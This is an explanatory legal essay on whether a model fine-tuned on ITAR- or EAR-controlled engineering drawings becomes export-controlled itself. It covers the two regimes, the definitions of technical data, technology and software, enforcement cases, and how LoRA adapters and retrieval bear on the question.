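# When Fine-Tuning on Controlled Technical Data Produces an Export-Controlled Model

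## Export controls and fine-tuning: the background

United States export controls are the federal rules on who may receive American weapons, sensitive goods and the technical information behind them. The rules on information apply at home as well as abroad, so showing a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in an Ohio office legally counts as an export.

Suppose a US defense contractor makes a part for a military radar. It downloads an open-weight AI model, one whose developer lets anyone download the numbers that make it work, and trains it further on a few thousand of its own engineering drawings, which include dimensions, tolerances, materials and assembly notes. Staff can now ask the model why a tolerance is so tight or have it draft a repair procedure. An engineer who would find this useful is a Dutch citizen on a work visa, and therefore a "foreign person". Broadly, that term covers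 anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and any entity not organized under US law. May the contractor let the engineer use the model?

The rule for the drawings is fairly clear. If they count as technical data, which is roughly the information needed to design, make or repair items on the government's list of military equipment, the contractor needs federal approval before the engineer sees them. But the engineer in this example never opens a drawing and would only use a model fine-tuned on them. No US regulation explicitly controls or exempts such a model.

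Lawyers treat the point as open. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a note for defense companies, lists model weights and training data among the things a company must now assess as possible technical data. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI wrote in 2026 that how international control standards apply to algorithms, training data and models is "open to interpretation", and that many governments are unclear about it themselves. The US government can also restrict individual models. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license to export two of them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. That directive covered one company's general-purpose models,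 so it does not settle the radar contractor's question.

### The two regimes

Two sets of regulations matter here. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items, known as defense articles, along with related services and technical data. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which have been based on the Export Control Reform Act since 2018.

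The EAR cover goods with both civil and military applications, which is why people often call them the "dual-use" rules. They also cover purely civilian goods and some exclusively military ones that do not warrant control under the ITAR, according to BIS's *Part 730*, the introduction to the EAR. In practice, then, a company first checks whether an item falls under the ITAR and turns to the EAR if it does not. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission administer separate rules for nuclear technology, chiefly under the Atomic Energy Act.

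Each regime uses a control list that describes items by their technical features or function. The ITAR's list is the US Munitions List. Its categories usually start with complete systems, then cover major equipment, parts and components, and end with the technical data and services directly related to all of these (State Department, 2022). A drawing of a radar part can therefore be on the list because the part is.

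The EAR's equivalent is the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3E001, for instance, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology, which is the EAR's term for information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The letter D stands for software. No letter stands for trained AI models, so anyone classifying one has to use an existing group.

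A license is the government's written permission for a particular export. The two regimes differ in how often an exporter needs one. Under the ITAR, every export of a listed item requires DDTC's advance approval unless a specific exemption applies. The exporter must also register with DDTC, and a manufacturer of defense articles must register even if it never exports anything. The American party applies for the license, since the foreign recipient generally cannot.

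Most exports under the EAR don't require a license application. An exporter finds the item's ECCN, checks a chart to see whether that ECCN requires a license for the destination country, and if it does, checks whether a License Exception covers the transaction. Unlisted items can still need a license because of who will receive them or how they will be used, and nearly every item needs one for export to an embargoed country such as Cuba.

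If the radar model falls under the ITAR, the contractor has to find an exemption or obtain approval, and the engineer's Dutch nationality mainly affects the contractor's chances of getting either. If the model falls under the EAR, the engineer's nationality may determine whether the contractor needs permission at all.

A company unsure which regime applies can file a commodity jurisdiction request. DDTC then determines whether the item is on the Munitions List, after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments. It considers the item's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use. DDTC must give a preliminary response within ten working days, and a company without a final answer after 45 days may request faster handling. Anyone may also request an advisory opinion on what the ITAR mean, but the opinion does not bind the State Department.

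### Liability without intent

A contractor that wrongly concludes its model is not export-controlled cannot rely on good faith to avoid enforcement. Williams Mullen's *Company Incurs $6 Million Penalty for Export of Controlled Software* describes a company that exported a program called MESG and told DDTC it had honestly believed that the ITAR did not cover it. DDTC acknowledged that claim in its charging letter but still brought the case. Besides paying the penalty, the company had to review its product classifications in detail and undergo a compliance audit, and any future buyer of the company takes on those obligations.

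The foreign recipient also does not have to be abroad or outside the company. DDTC fined Precision Castparts, which makes metal parts for the gas turbines in military aircraft, $3 million because foreign nationals working for one of its subsidiaries received technical data without authorization, according to JD Supra's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations*. The case parallels the drawings half of the radar example and did not involve AI.

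The leading case on the Commerce side involves FedEx. In 2017 BIS accused the company of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign parties to whom exports need a license. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only when the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle and then sued, arguing that Commerce had no authority to hold it strictly liable, regardless of what it knew or intended, for aiding someone else's violation. Judge Millett, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). The decision concerned aiding and abetting, and Millett noted that some other EAR violations do require knowledge or willfulness.

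Criminal liability, by contrast, typically requires a willful violation, as Williams Mullen explains for the Arms Export Control Act and Millett for the 2018 act. Criminal penalties under the EAR are up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The civil maximum, according to the January 2025 figure in BIS's *Penalties*, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges.

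The FedEx case also matters to AI developers because it shows how hard it is to challenge export decisions in court. Congress has exempted Commerce's export decisions from the ordinary process by which courts review federal agencies. FedEx therefore had to show that the department had plainly and openly exceeded limits set by Congress, which Millett, borrowing from an earlier ruling, called "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The State Department considers its ITAR decisions exempt from that process too. If either agency announces that a fine-tuned model is controlled, a company that disagrees will have a hard time overturning the announcement in court. Until then, the company bears the risk that its own interpretation of the rules is wrong.

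### What training does to a model

How the rules apply depends partly on what training does to a model. A language model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers those calculations use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, describes the weights as numerical values that the model has learned in training and that determine its output for a given input. Someone who has the weights and the architecture has a working copy of the model.

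Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The developer starts with arbitrary weights and a vast body of text split into short pieces called tokens, trillions of them for the largest models. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. Repeating this over the whole body of text produces a model that can write, translate and answer questions. Each document contributes a share of many small weight adjustments, and no step stores a copy of the document in the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a document's share is ever large enough for the model to reproduce it.

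Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as training from scratch, but it starts from finished weights and uses a smaller, chosen dataset. Here that dataset is the radar drawings, as images or as text taken from them, and training usually makes several passes through it. Fine-tuning takes far less expertise, money and computing than training from scratch, as NTIA notes, which is why a maker of radar parts can do it. Open weights also let the contractor run everything on its own machines, without sending the drawings to the model's developer.

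The contractor's starting model already contains some information about weapons. An article in the online law journal Just Security argues that today's most capable models can likely generate the kind of information that the ITAR and the EAR restrict. If the fine-tuned model gives a good answer about the radar part, that answer may reflect the drawings, the public text used in pre-training, or both.

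Instead of retraining the whole model, many companies train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can store in a separate file. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. The most common type of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a matrix *W* frozen and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*, so that the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank (the shorter dimension of *B* and *A*) of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. The downloaded model stays as its developer published it, and everything the drawings contributed is in the adapter file. The contractor can keep that file separate, delete it, or merge it permanently into the base weights.

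In retrieval, the contractor puts the drawings in a searchable database instead of training the model on them. When someone asks a question, ordinary software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The model's weights do not change, so if the contractor removes the database, the model retains nothing from the drawings. An engineer using the system may still read controlled information in the answers. But that information is in the database and the output, as with any document system, and the model file raises no new export-control question. A company can combine retrieval with fine-tuning, and users often cannot tell which one produced an answer.

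### Four possible grounds for control

If fine-tuning has made the radar model export-controlled, some fact about the model must explain why. There are four candidates.

The first possible basis for control is the origin of the data. On this view, the model is controlled because the contractor made it from controlled drawings, regardless of what it can do. The second is the model's purpose. The contractor built it to help people make and repair a military radar part, and control lists often cover software based on what it was designed for. The third is recoverable content, meaning whether a user could extract the drawings' dimensions and tolerances by questioning the model or examining its weights. The fourth is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, which is a rough proxy for its capability.

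The four grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a contractor used controlled radar drawings to teach a model to tidy up the layout of parts lists, the model would have a controlled origin but no military purpose. A radar-repair assistant built entirely from published textbooks would have a military purpose without being fine-tuned on controlled data. Either model might or might not reproduce a drawing when prompted. Compute matters little here, because fine-tuning on a few thousand drawings adds almost nothing to the compute used to train the base model. It is on the list because it is the only one of the four grounds that a US regulation has expressly applied to model weights. In January 2025 Commerce placed controls on the weights of the most advanced models, as the law firm King & Spalding reported at the time. It never enforced them, and it formally withdrew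 them in November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

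## Which information is export-controlled

The radar contractor must know which of its files the export rules cover before it can tell whether it fine-tuned its model on controlled data. Coverage depends mainly on what the information is for and whether the public can already get it. The ITAR and the EAR differ on both points, so exporting information that Commerce does not control may still require State Department approval.

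### Technical data under the ITAR

eCFR's *Technical data*, the page for this definition in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, lists four kinds of material. The broadest is information "required" for work on a defense article at any stage, from designing and building it to operating, testing, repairing or modifying it. It may take the form of blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, instructions or documentation. If the radar part is a defense article, the contractor's drawings and assembly notes are technical data.

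The reasoning behind a design can also be export-controlled. The ITAR call it design methodology, which includes the rationale for a particular decision, lessons learned, and databases of safety factors or failure criteria, according to eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*. A note on why a tolerance is so tight fits that description. Some exemptions don't cover design methodology. For instance, when the Defense Department asks a company in writing for a bid, the company may share manufacturing drawings with nationals of NATO countries without a license, but not design methodology or manufacturing know-how, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. Under that exemption, the contractor could show its Dutch engineer the drawing but would have to withhold the note about the tolerance.

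The test is looser for classified information, which only has to relate to a defense article, a defense service or a "600-series" item, meaning a military item that Commerce controls under an ECCN such as 9A610. A repair manual for a 9A610 aircraft is therefore regulated by Commerce if it is unclassified and by State if it is classified.

The definition of technical data also covers information under an invention secrecy order. The Patent and Trademark Office issues these orders to stop inventors from disclosing inventions when publication could harm national security. Information under such an order is technical data even if the invention has nothing to do with weapons.

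The remaining category is software, which counts if it is "directly related" to a defense article. Whether a model's weights are software is a separate question. The Munitions List uses the same phrase for technical data in general. Commerce has given the fullest official explanation of it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2016 rule. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* treats information as outside the ITAR if it merely has something to do with how a defense article eventually works. BIS expected State to propose its own definition, and in the meantime it referred exporters to the dictionary and, for doubtful cases, to DDTC.

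### Technology under the EAR

The EAR's counterpart to technical data is "technology," which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The item can be anything the EAR cover, so a factory's instructions for building a toaster are technology. Exporters rarely need a license for such information, because technology that is not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99, which companies can send to most places without one.

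The list itself is narrower, because its technology entries generally cover only "required" technology. The EAR defines this as the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance levels, characteristics or functions that put an item on the list.

BIS illustrates the word "required" with a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production techniques A, B and C can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings it to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the factory needs all five to build the controlled version. D and E stay controlled even when used to make another product, because the definition allows different products to share required technology.

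Some entries set no performance threshold. ECCN 9A610, for example, covers certain military aircraft simply because they are specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft military is then "required", however minor it is.

The ITAR use the word "required" without defining it. In its proposed rule *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the State Department acknowledged this and proposed the EAR's definition, along with a detailed test for "peculiarly responsible". Commerce proposed the same test. BIS reported the next year that twelve commenters had told Commerce the test was confusing and would greatly expand its controls, and that the two agencies had dropped their common definitions. In August 2026, the ITAR's definition of technical data still used "required" without defining it.

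This gap matters to anyone sorting training data. A company making the 400 MHz product can cite a regulation that leaves techniques A, B and C off the Commerce list, but a company making a defense article has no such regulation. The defense company can argue that "required" means the same thing under both sets of rules, and DDTC can answer that the word has its ordinary meaning and covers whatever the company needs to make the article. Until State defines the term, the cautious course is to assume the broader meaning.

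The ITAR and the Commerce rules also treat repair notes differently. Under the ITAR, information required for repair is technical data even if it covers nothing else. Some Commerce entries control technology for "use", which BIS has long read to mean operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing all together, so notes on repair alone fall outside them. Other entries list repair separately and may cover the notes, so a contractor has to check the particular entry.

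The contractor must also work out which regime applies to each drawing. Information generally falls under the same regime as the item it describes. Many parts of military systems are on the Commerce list even though the complete system is on the Munitions List. BIS gives the example of a Commerce-controlled component installed in an aircraft on the Munitions List, where the drawings for the component remain under the EAR. By the same reasoning, the radar drawings could be Commerce technology even if the radar itself is a defense article. Conversely, information for making an ITAR component stays under the ITAR even when the factory makes it with Commerce-controlled equipment.

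### One report with several answers

A single document can contain information in several of these classes. BIS's 2016 rule describes a company that makes a civil aircraft switch (ECCN 9A991) and then modifies it for a military aircraft. The modified switch falls under 9A610. Technology common to both switches falls under 9E991, which is lightly controlled, and the additional technology for the military version falls under 9E610, which is strictly controlled.

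Suppose the company kept a single engineering report on both switches, and that a team collecting training data found it. The report might break down like this:

| Passage in the report | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-brochure paragraph on what the switch does | Outside both regimes | The company gives it to anyone, competitors included |
| Textbook page on how current heats a metal contact | Outside both regimes | Published, and a general engineering principle |
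| Unit prices and delivery dates | Outside both regimes | Not information for making or using the switch |
| Drawing of the housing that both versions use | EAR, 9E991 | Common to the civil and military switches |
| Plating recipe that only the military version needs | EAR, 9E610 | Peculiar to the military version |
| Repair steps for the missile launcher the switch operates | ITAR technical data | Required to repair a defense article |

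The housing and plating rows follow BIS's example, and the others apply the definitions to passages that such a report could plausibly contain. If the Dutch engineer worked at this company, the company could share the housing drawing with the engineer without a license. It would need a license or a License Exception to share the plating recipe, as it would for nationals of nearly every country, and State Department approval or an exemption to share the launcher repair steps. Giving the engineer the whole report would release all three.

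The plating recipe in the example would be easy to misjudge. It doesn't mention a weapon, and a chemist might recognize most of the steps from ordinary industrial practice. It is under 9E610 because of what it does for this switch. A keyword search for military terms would find the launcher steps but miss the recipe.

### Information the rules leave out

Both regimes exclude information that is already public, but they differ on how information becomes public. The ITAR exclude information "in the public domain", which they define by a list of routes. CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, a copy of the regulation, lists sales at newsstands and bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, public release after government approval, and fundamental research at universities. The internet is not on the list, and DDTC once took the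 position that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain, according to the Export Law Blog, which export lawyers write.

State also maintains that a company needs approval before it publishes technical data. In its 2015 proposal, State described this as an existing requirement that it was only making more explicit, and said that data published without approval remained subject to the ITAR. Under the proposal, passing on such data would have been a violation only for people who knew the approval was missing. None of that wording is in the current definition, so a company that relies on the knowledge condition is relying on a proposal that never took effect. The proposal is still good evidence of how State reads its own rules.

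Commerce has a more generous exclusion, for "published" information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology is published once anyone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. Commenters on the 2016 rule called this a loophole that invited abuse, but BIS kept it and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. The exclusion doesn't cover some encryption software or files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun.

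It is unclear whether posting information removes it from export control when the person who posts it is not its rightful owner. A commenter noted that the definition does not address this case, and BIS agreed, adding only that other laws do. The University of Nevada, Reno's guidance for researchers, *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, describes the EAR rule as allowing publication by anyone not barred by a confidentiality agreement or similar restriction. On that reading, posting stolen information does not release it from control.

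These differences matter when a company adds web pages to its training set. Suppose its scraper collects a leaked repair manual for a missile and a process sheet that a machine-tool company chose to post. The process sheet is published, so the EAR no longer cover it. In State's view, the missile manual is still technical data, even though thousands of people may have downloaded it. Since both documents are online, the company has to look at what each one describes and who released it to tell them apart.

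Technical data that the responsible government agency has approved for unlimited public release needs no license, even if nobody has published it yet. Defense Department reports often carry this approval on the cover as "Distribution Statement A".

The regimes also differ on teaching, because the ITAR exclusion depends on the content and the EAR exclusion on where it is taught. The ITAR exclude general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The EAR exclude information that an academic institution releases by instruction in a catalog course or its teaching laboratory. In 2015 BIS proposed adopting the ITAR's wording, but 27 commenters objected that "general" and "commonly" could bring courses with advanced or novel content under control, and BIS restored the old text. The content of a graduate seminar on a new radar technique is therefore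 excluded from the EAR, but it might be too specialized to count as a general principle under the ITAR. The EAR's course exclusion does not cover a company's internal training manual, since the company is not an academic institution.

Both the ITAR and the EAR exclude some descriptions written for customers. The ITAR exclude basic marketing information on function or purpose and general system descriptions of defense articles, while the EAR exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions". When commenters objected to the word "non-proprietary", BIS kept it and said that whether the holder would readily share the information with competitors is a fairly reliable guide to whether the EAR cover it. That guide works well for brochures but poorly for a spec sheet that a company gives to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement.

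Fundamental research is the exclusion that AI developers are most likely to claim, since many of them publish their work. Both regimes generally exclude research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The ITAR exclusion covers only science and engineering research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. It does not apply if the university accepts restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and imposes specific controls on access to the results.

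The EAR do not limit where fundamental research takes place, so research at a company can qualify. Mathematics and the software that results from the work can also qualify. The researchers must intend to publish and be free to do so. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, but if the company decides to keep the results proprietary, they become subject to the EAR from that point, even if the dataset itself has not changed.

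Neither version exempts the material that goes into the research. The EAR's exclusion does not apply to controlled technology released to researchers so that they can do the work. Under University of Hawaii guidance for faculty, a sponsor's input data may remain restricted to US persons even when foreign colleagues may see the results. If the radar contractor gave its drawings to a university laboratory for an openly published study of fine-tuning, the drawings would still be technical data.

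### Can public facts become controlled together?

A training set made up entirely of public documents can reveal information that no single document reveals. Neither the ITAR's definition of "public domain" nor the EAR's definition of "published" has a rule for compilations, but Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, does. It allows the government to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

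The case against a similar export rule rests mostly on the text of the regulations. The exclusions apply to information, and 500 published papers are still published after someone copies them into one folder. The copying creates nothing new for the ITAR or the EAR to cover. A rule that controlled compilations of published information would also be impractical, because every engineering library is a compilation.

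The case for controlling compilations of public information is that assembling facts often produces a new one. Suppose public sources list twenty alloys that might suit a radar housing. An engineer tests them all and finds that only one meets the military's vibration requirement. None of the sources contained that result, and it could be technical data even though the list is public. The ITAR's description of design methodology includes databases that establish a defense article's requirements, with no exception for databases built from public figures.

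The sounder conclusion is that a compilation is controlled only for what it newly reveals. A plain collection adds nothing, and test results, corrections and conclusions may add a great deal. The difficult case lies between them, where an expert selects a handful of published methods and discards the rest. Every method is public, yet the selection tells a reader which ones work. A company that curates training data on a military subject does this deliberately, since choosing good examples is much of the job. It should treat the selection itself as unpublished information and ask whether that selection would help someone make or repair a controlled item. (Information that a model puts together on its own raises a further issue, about outputs.)

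### Classified, proprietary and CUI

Many companies sort their files by labels that have other purposes, and none of these labels settles a file's export status.

Classified information is information the government has formally decided to keep secret under an executive order. Most export-controlled information is unclassified. During the 2016 rulemaking, one commenter argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it paid for. BIS called this incorrect, since it has authority to control unclassified technology. Marking a drawing "unclassified" therefore does not authorize anyone to show it to a foreign colleague.

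Companies label information "proprietary" when they want to keep it from competitors. The label does not put information on a control list. A secret soup recipe is proprietary, for example, but exporting it to most countries needs no license. Secrecy still affects export status, because information that a company keeps to itself cannot qualify for the easiest exclusions, which cover published information and non-proprietary system descriptions.

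BIS has said that copyright protection does not by itself prevent information from being published in the export sense, so a radar textbook may be both copyrighted and published. A company may need the publisher's permission to train on the book but not an export license.

Controlled Unclassified Information, or CUI, causes the most confusion because the name sounds like it means export-controlled. President Obama created the label in 2010 to replace various agency markings such as "For Official Use Only". It covers unclassified information that the government holds, or that a contractor creates or holds on the government's behalf, when a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting it. Export-controlled information is one category in the National Archives' CUI registry, which also includes categories unrelated to weapons, such as tax records and certain personal data.

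Some information is both controlled unclassified information (CUI) and technical data, but some is only one of the two. Drawings that a radar contractor made under a Defense Department contract may be both. If the contractor designed another radar part with its own money for its own product line, those drawings could be technical data without being CUI. A personnel file that it handles for the government may be CUI and have no export status. CUI rules mainly cover how information must be safeguarded, including the contractor's computer security, while export rules cover which foreign persons may receive it. Giving a CUI drawing to a US citizen in the United States is not an export, but CUI rules may still prohibit it if that person has no need to see the drawing.

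A contractor that filters its files for the CUI marking would miss controlled drawings from its private projects. It would also include personnel records and other material that the ITAR does not cover.

### Sorting a training set

*The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*, a Lexpert article on Canadian law by lawyers at the Canadian firm Lavery, describes training as risky if the dataset contains controlled technical information and users can extract it from the system. To assess the first condition, a company has to know the export-control status of each document.

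A folder's name is a poor guide to which of its files are export-controlled. Suppose the radar contractor trained a model on 4,000 files from a folder called "Radar engineering". The folder might hold 2,500 drawings and assembly notes for the part, 900 supplier catalogs and published standards, 400 drawings for a civil product and 200 price lists. If the contractor records the whole folder as ITAR data, it overstates how much controlled information it used and may keep staff away from a later model trained only on the catalogs. If it labels the folder as catalogs and published standards, the largest public component, it hides 2,500 files that may need a license.

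For each document, someone has to identify the item the information concerns, find its entry on the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List, and check whether the information meets the applicable definition. They then have to check whether an exclusion applies and support it with evidence, such as a journal citation, a release approval, or a record of who posted the page. The company has to split documents like the switch report or treat the whole file as strictly as its most sensitive passage.

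The company should record the classification of each document before training. Software that prepares text for a model usually cuts documents into short pieces, so the export warning on a cover sheet may end up in a different piece from the drawing notes on page seven. The finished weights contain no list of the files used to train them. The record also needs a date, because the status of information can change. A paper may be published a month after training, or a laboratory may decide to keep its results private. Without such a record, the company may be unable to show which drawings it used to train the radar model, how they were classified, and when the training took place.

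## Whether model weights are technical data, technology or software

After sorting its training files, the radar contractor must still classify the resulting model weights. Export rules have one set of tests for information and another for software, and neither the ITAR nor the EAR specifies which applies to weights. The choice affects how closely the model must relate to a weapon before the rules cover it, and whether a foreign employee in the United States may have a copy.

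### What depends on the category

The ITAR defines technical data to include information "required for" work on a defense article and software "directly related" to one. The definition in the eCFR excludes software from the clause on information, so the contractor has to decide which test applies to each file.

The "required" and "directly related" tests can give different answers. Suppose the contractor fine-tunes a model to write quiz questions about the radar part for apprentices. Technicians can repair the part without the quiz, so it is hard to call the weights information required for repair. But the model exists only because of that part, and DDTC could reasonably call it software directly related to a defense article.

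The two tests differ less than their wording suggests, because the Munitions List categories control technical data "directly related to" the articles they describe, as the firearms-related excerpt in eCFR shows. Information must therefore meet both tests, while software must meet only the looser "directly related to" test.

Under the EAR, the category also determines who may handle the model inside the United States. Commerce treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export", but it does not apply this rule to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. The ITAR's deemed-export rule also covers object code, because it applies to technical data, which includes software in any form.

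| If the weights are | ITAR test | Usual EAR test | Does giving a copy to a foreign employee in the US count as an export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or technology | Required for work on a defense article, and directly related to it | "Required" for work on a listed item | Yes, under both regimes |
| Software | Directly related to a defense article | Named on the list, or "specially designed" for a listed item | ITAR: yes. EAR: yes for source code, no for object code |

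If the radar part is on the Commerce list, the contractor would like the model weights to count as object code, since giving the Dutch engineer a copy in the United States would then not be a deemed export. Sending them to the Netherlands would still be an export.

### Weights under the ITAR's definition of software

The ITAR define software broadly. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the term "includes but is not limited to" system functional design, logic flow, algorithms, application programs, operating systems, and support software for tasks such as diagnosis and repair. A radar-repair assistant fits easily in that last group.

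A reasonable objection is that weights are data, in the way that a spreadsheet is data for the program that opens it. Weights do nothing until a separate program loads them and does the arithmetic, and that program is often public software that runs thousands of other models.

The same public program can translate French with one set of weights and draft radar repair instructions with another, so most of what a user would call the software's function comes from the weights. The ITAR define the function of software as the actions it performs, and their list of software examples is open-ended. Software is therefore the better fit for weights under the ITAR, although DDTC could still treat a particular file as information.

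Model weights can fall under the ITAR even if they are classified as software. The law firm Miller Canfield explains that the ITAR can cover software either because the Munitions List names it, as with military cryptographic software, or because it meets the definition of technical data. A radar-repair model would normally fall in the second group.

The case for treating weights as information is strongest when the model does engineering work. The ITAR describe "engineering analysis" as the methods and tools used to design a defense article or evaluate its performance, including computer models and simulations. A network that predicts when a radar housing will crack under vibration fits that description closely. An exporter that sends a foreign factory a build-to-print package, meaning drawings from which the factory can make a part without further help, may not disclose engineering analysis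 in it.

The ITAR's definition of a defense article also covers "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data". Because "models" appears next to "mockups", it most naturally means physical replicas. The broader phrase "other items" could include a weights file, but only if the file reveals technical data, which depends on what someone can recover from it.

### Weights under the EAR's definitions

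Commerce's definitions are narrower and suggest the opposite conclusion. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. Under a literal reading, the LoRA adapter described earlier is not software, because none of its 131,072 numbers is an instruction.

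The adapter is even harder to classify as object code. Commerce defines object code as the executable form of source code that a programming system has compiled. Nobody wrote source code for the adapter's numbers, and no compiler produced them. The file resembles object code in that a person who opens it learns almost nothing. But developers can fine-tune the weights further, which makes them more like source code, the form that programmers edit. A contractor that relies on the object-code exclusion for a bare weights file takes a considerable risk. It has a better argument for excluding the compiled program that runs the weights.

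The file's form fits technology more easily. Commerce's definition includes tables, formulae, computer-aided design files and electronic media, so information can qualify even when people need a computer to read it. The definition also includes "models", but that is weak evidence about today's AI models. The word has been in the text since at least 1996, well before they existed, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

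The harder requirement is that the information must be necessary for work on some item. A design file for a radar part meets it because a machinist can make the part from the file. Nobody can make a part by reading the adapter's weights, but an engineer could ask the working model for a tolerance. If the model gave the right one, the contractor would have difficulty denying that the weights contain information for production. A model that only reformatted parts lists would have no such link to production.

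When the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, it put them in ECCN 4E091, a technology entry that it has since withdrawn. On a literal reading of the EAR, however, some weights could be neither software nor technology. A downloaded file hardly fits the remaining category, commodities, which covers articles, materials and supplies. Commerce has not accepted this reading, which would put many models outside the EAR altogether.

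The same choice exists internationally. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states agree on common control lists, has separate munitions entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22). SIPRI considers either possible for a trained model. It notes that the arrangement's examples of technical data include models, formulae and tables, and that the term could "conceivably" extend to algorithms, training data and finished models. A contractor may thus have to treat the same file as software under the ITAR and as technology under the EAR, because the definitions differ.

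### The argument from origin

The shortest argument for controlling the radar model is that its weights derive from export-controlled drawings and are therefore export-controlled.

The claim about the drawings is true of some of the contractor's files but not others. Even when a drawing is controlled, the rules restrict only who may receive it. US employees who train a model on such drawings inside the United States, on a system no foreign person can access, have not exported anything.

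The weights derive from the drawings in a causal sense, since training on different files would have produced different numbers. This doesn't establish how much the drawings contributed. In a merged model, fine-tuning on the drawings adjusted numbers that came mostly from training on other text. In a separate adapter, every number comes from fine-tuning, although the values also depend on the frozen base model. Separating the adapter makes it easier to attribute the numbers to the drawings, but it doesn't show what information they convey.

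The conclusion follows only if everything derived from controlled data is itself controlled. Neither the ITAR's definition of technical data nor the EAR's definition of technology includes that rule, and it would produce absurd results. It would control a count of the drawings or their average file size, though nobody needs either to design, make or repair a radar.

Some parts of the regulations also classify derived information by the item it is for. Under a note in Commerce's definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design is technology for that new item. If engineers adapt a military switch for a washing machine, they classify the new drawings by the washing-machine switch. But "required" technology stays controlled when products share it, so the engineers have to compare the techniques themselves, and the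 drawing's origin does not decide its classification.

Under Executive Order 13526, a person who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document must carry the classification forward. Even that rule applies only if the new document contains the classified information in some form. The ITAR and the EAR have no general equivalent for unclassified technical information, though a summary of a controlled drawing can itself meet the definition of technical data.

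Law firms treat the data and the model as separate questions. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) advises companies to check training data "regardless of whether the AI software itself is controlled", because a model trained on controlled data is more likely to produce controlled answers. It also warns that a company may violate the rules before training ends, for instance by sending files to workers abroad for labeling or by giving scientists in several countries access to the dataset. It does not argue that the model inherits the status of its data.

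The origin of the training data still matters as evidence. If a company trained a model on missile drawings, an investigator would have good reason to ask what the company wanted the model to do and whether the drawings can be recovered from it. A company that trained only on textbooks could answer those questions more easily. Training on the drawings is a reason to examine the model, but the examination could find that the model is not controlled.

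### The rules that do follow origin

Several export rules treat an item differently depending on what it was made from or with. If the radar model inherited the drawings' status, it would most likely be through these rules.

Steptoe explains that US-origin items remain subject to the EAR wherever they go, so the contractor's model stays under the EAR's jurisdiction when someone copies it to a server in Amsterdam. That alone does not mean the copy needs a license.

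The direct-product rules extend this jurisdiction to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Commerce defines a direct product as the "immediate product" that someone gets by using technology or software, and it counts processes and services as products. If a Dutch factory uses US drawings to machine a radar part, the part is a direct product of the drawings. If the factory instead trains a model on the drawings, the model could also be a direct product, because the factory used the drawings to produce it. On a narrower reading, using a production drawing means following it to make something, whereas in training the drawing is raw material and the training software produces the model. The inclusion of processes and services slightly favors the broader reading, and the word "immediate" favors the narrower one.

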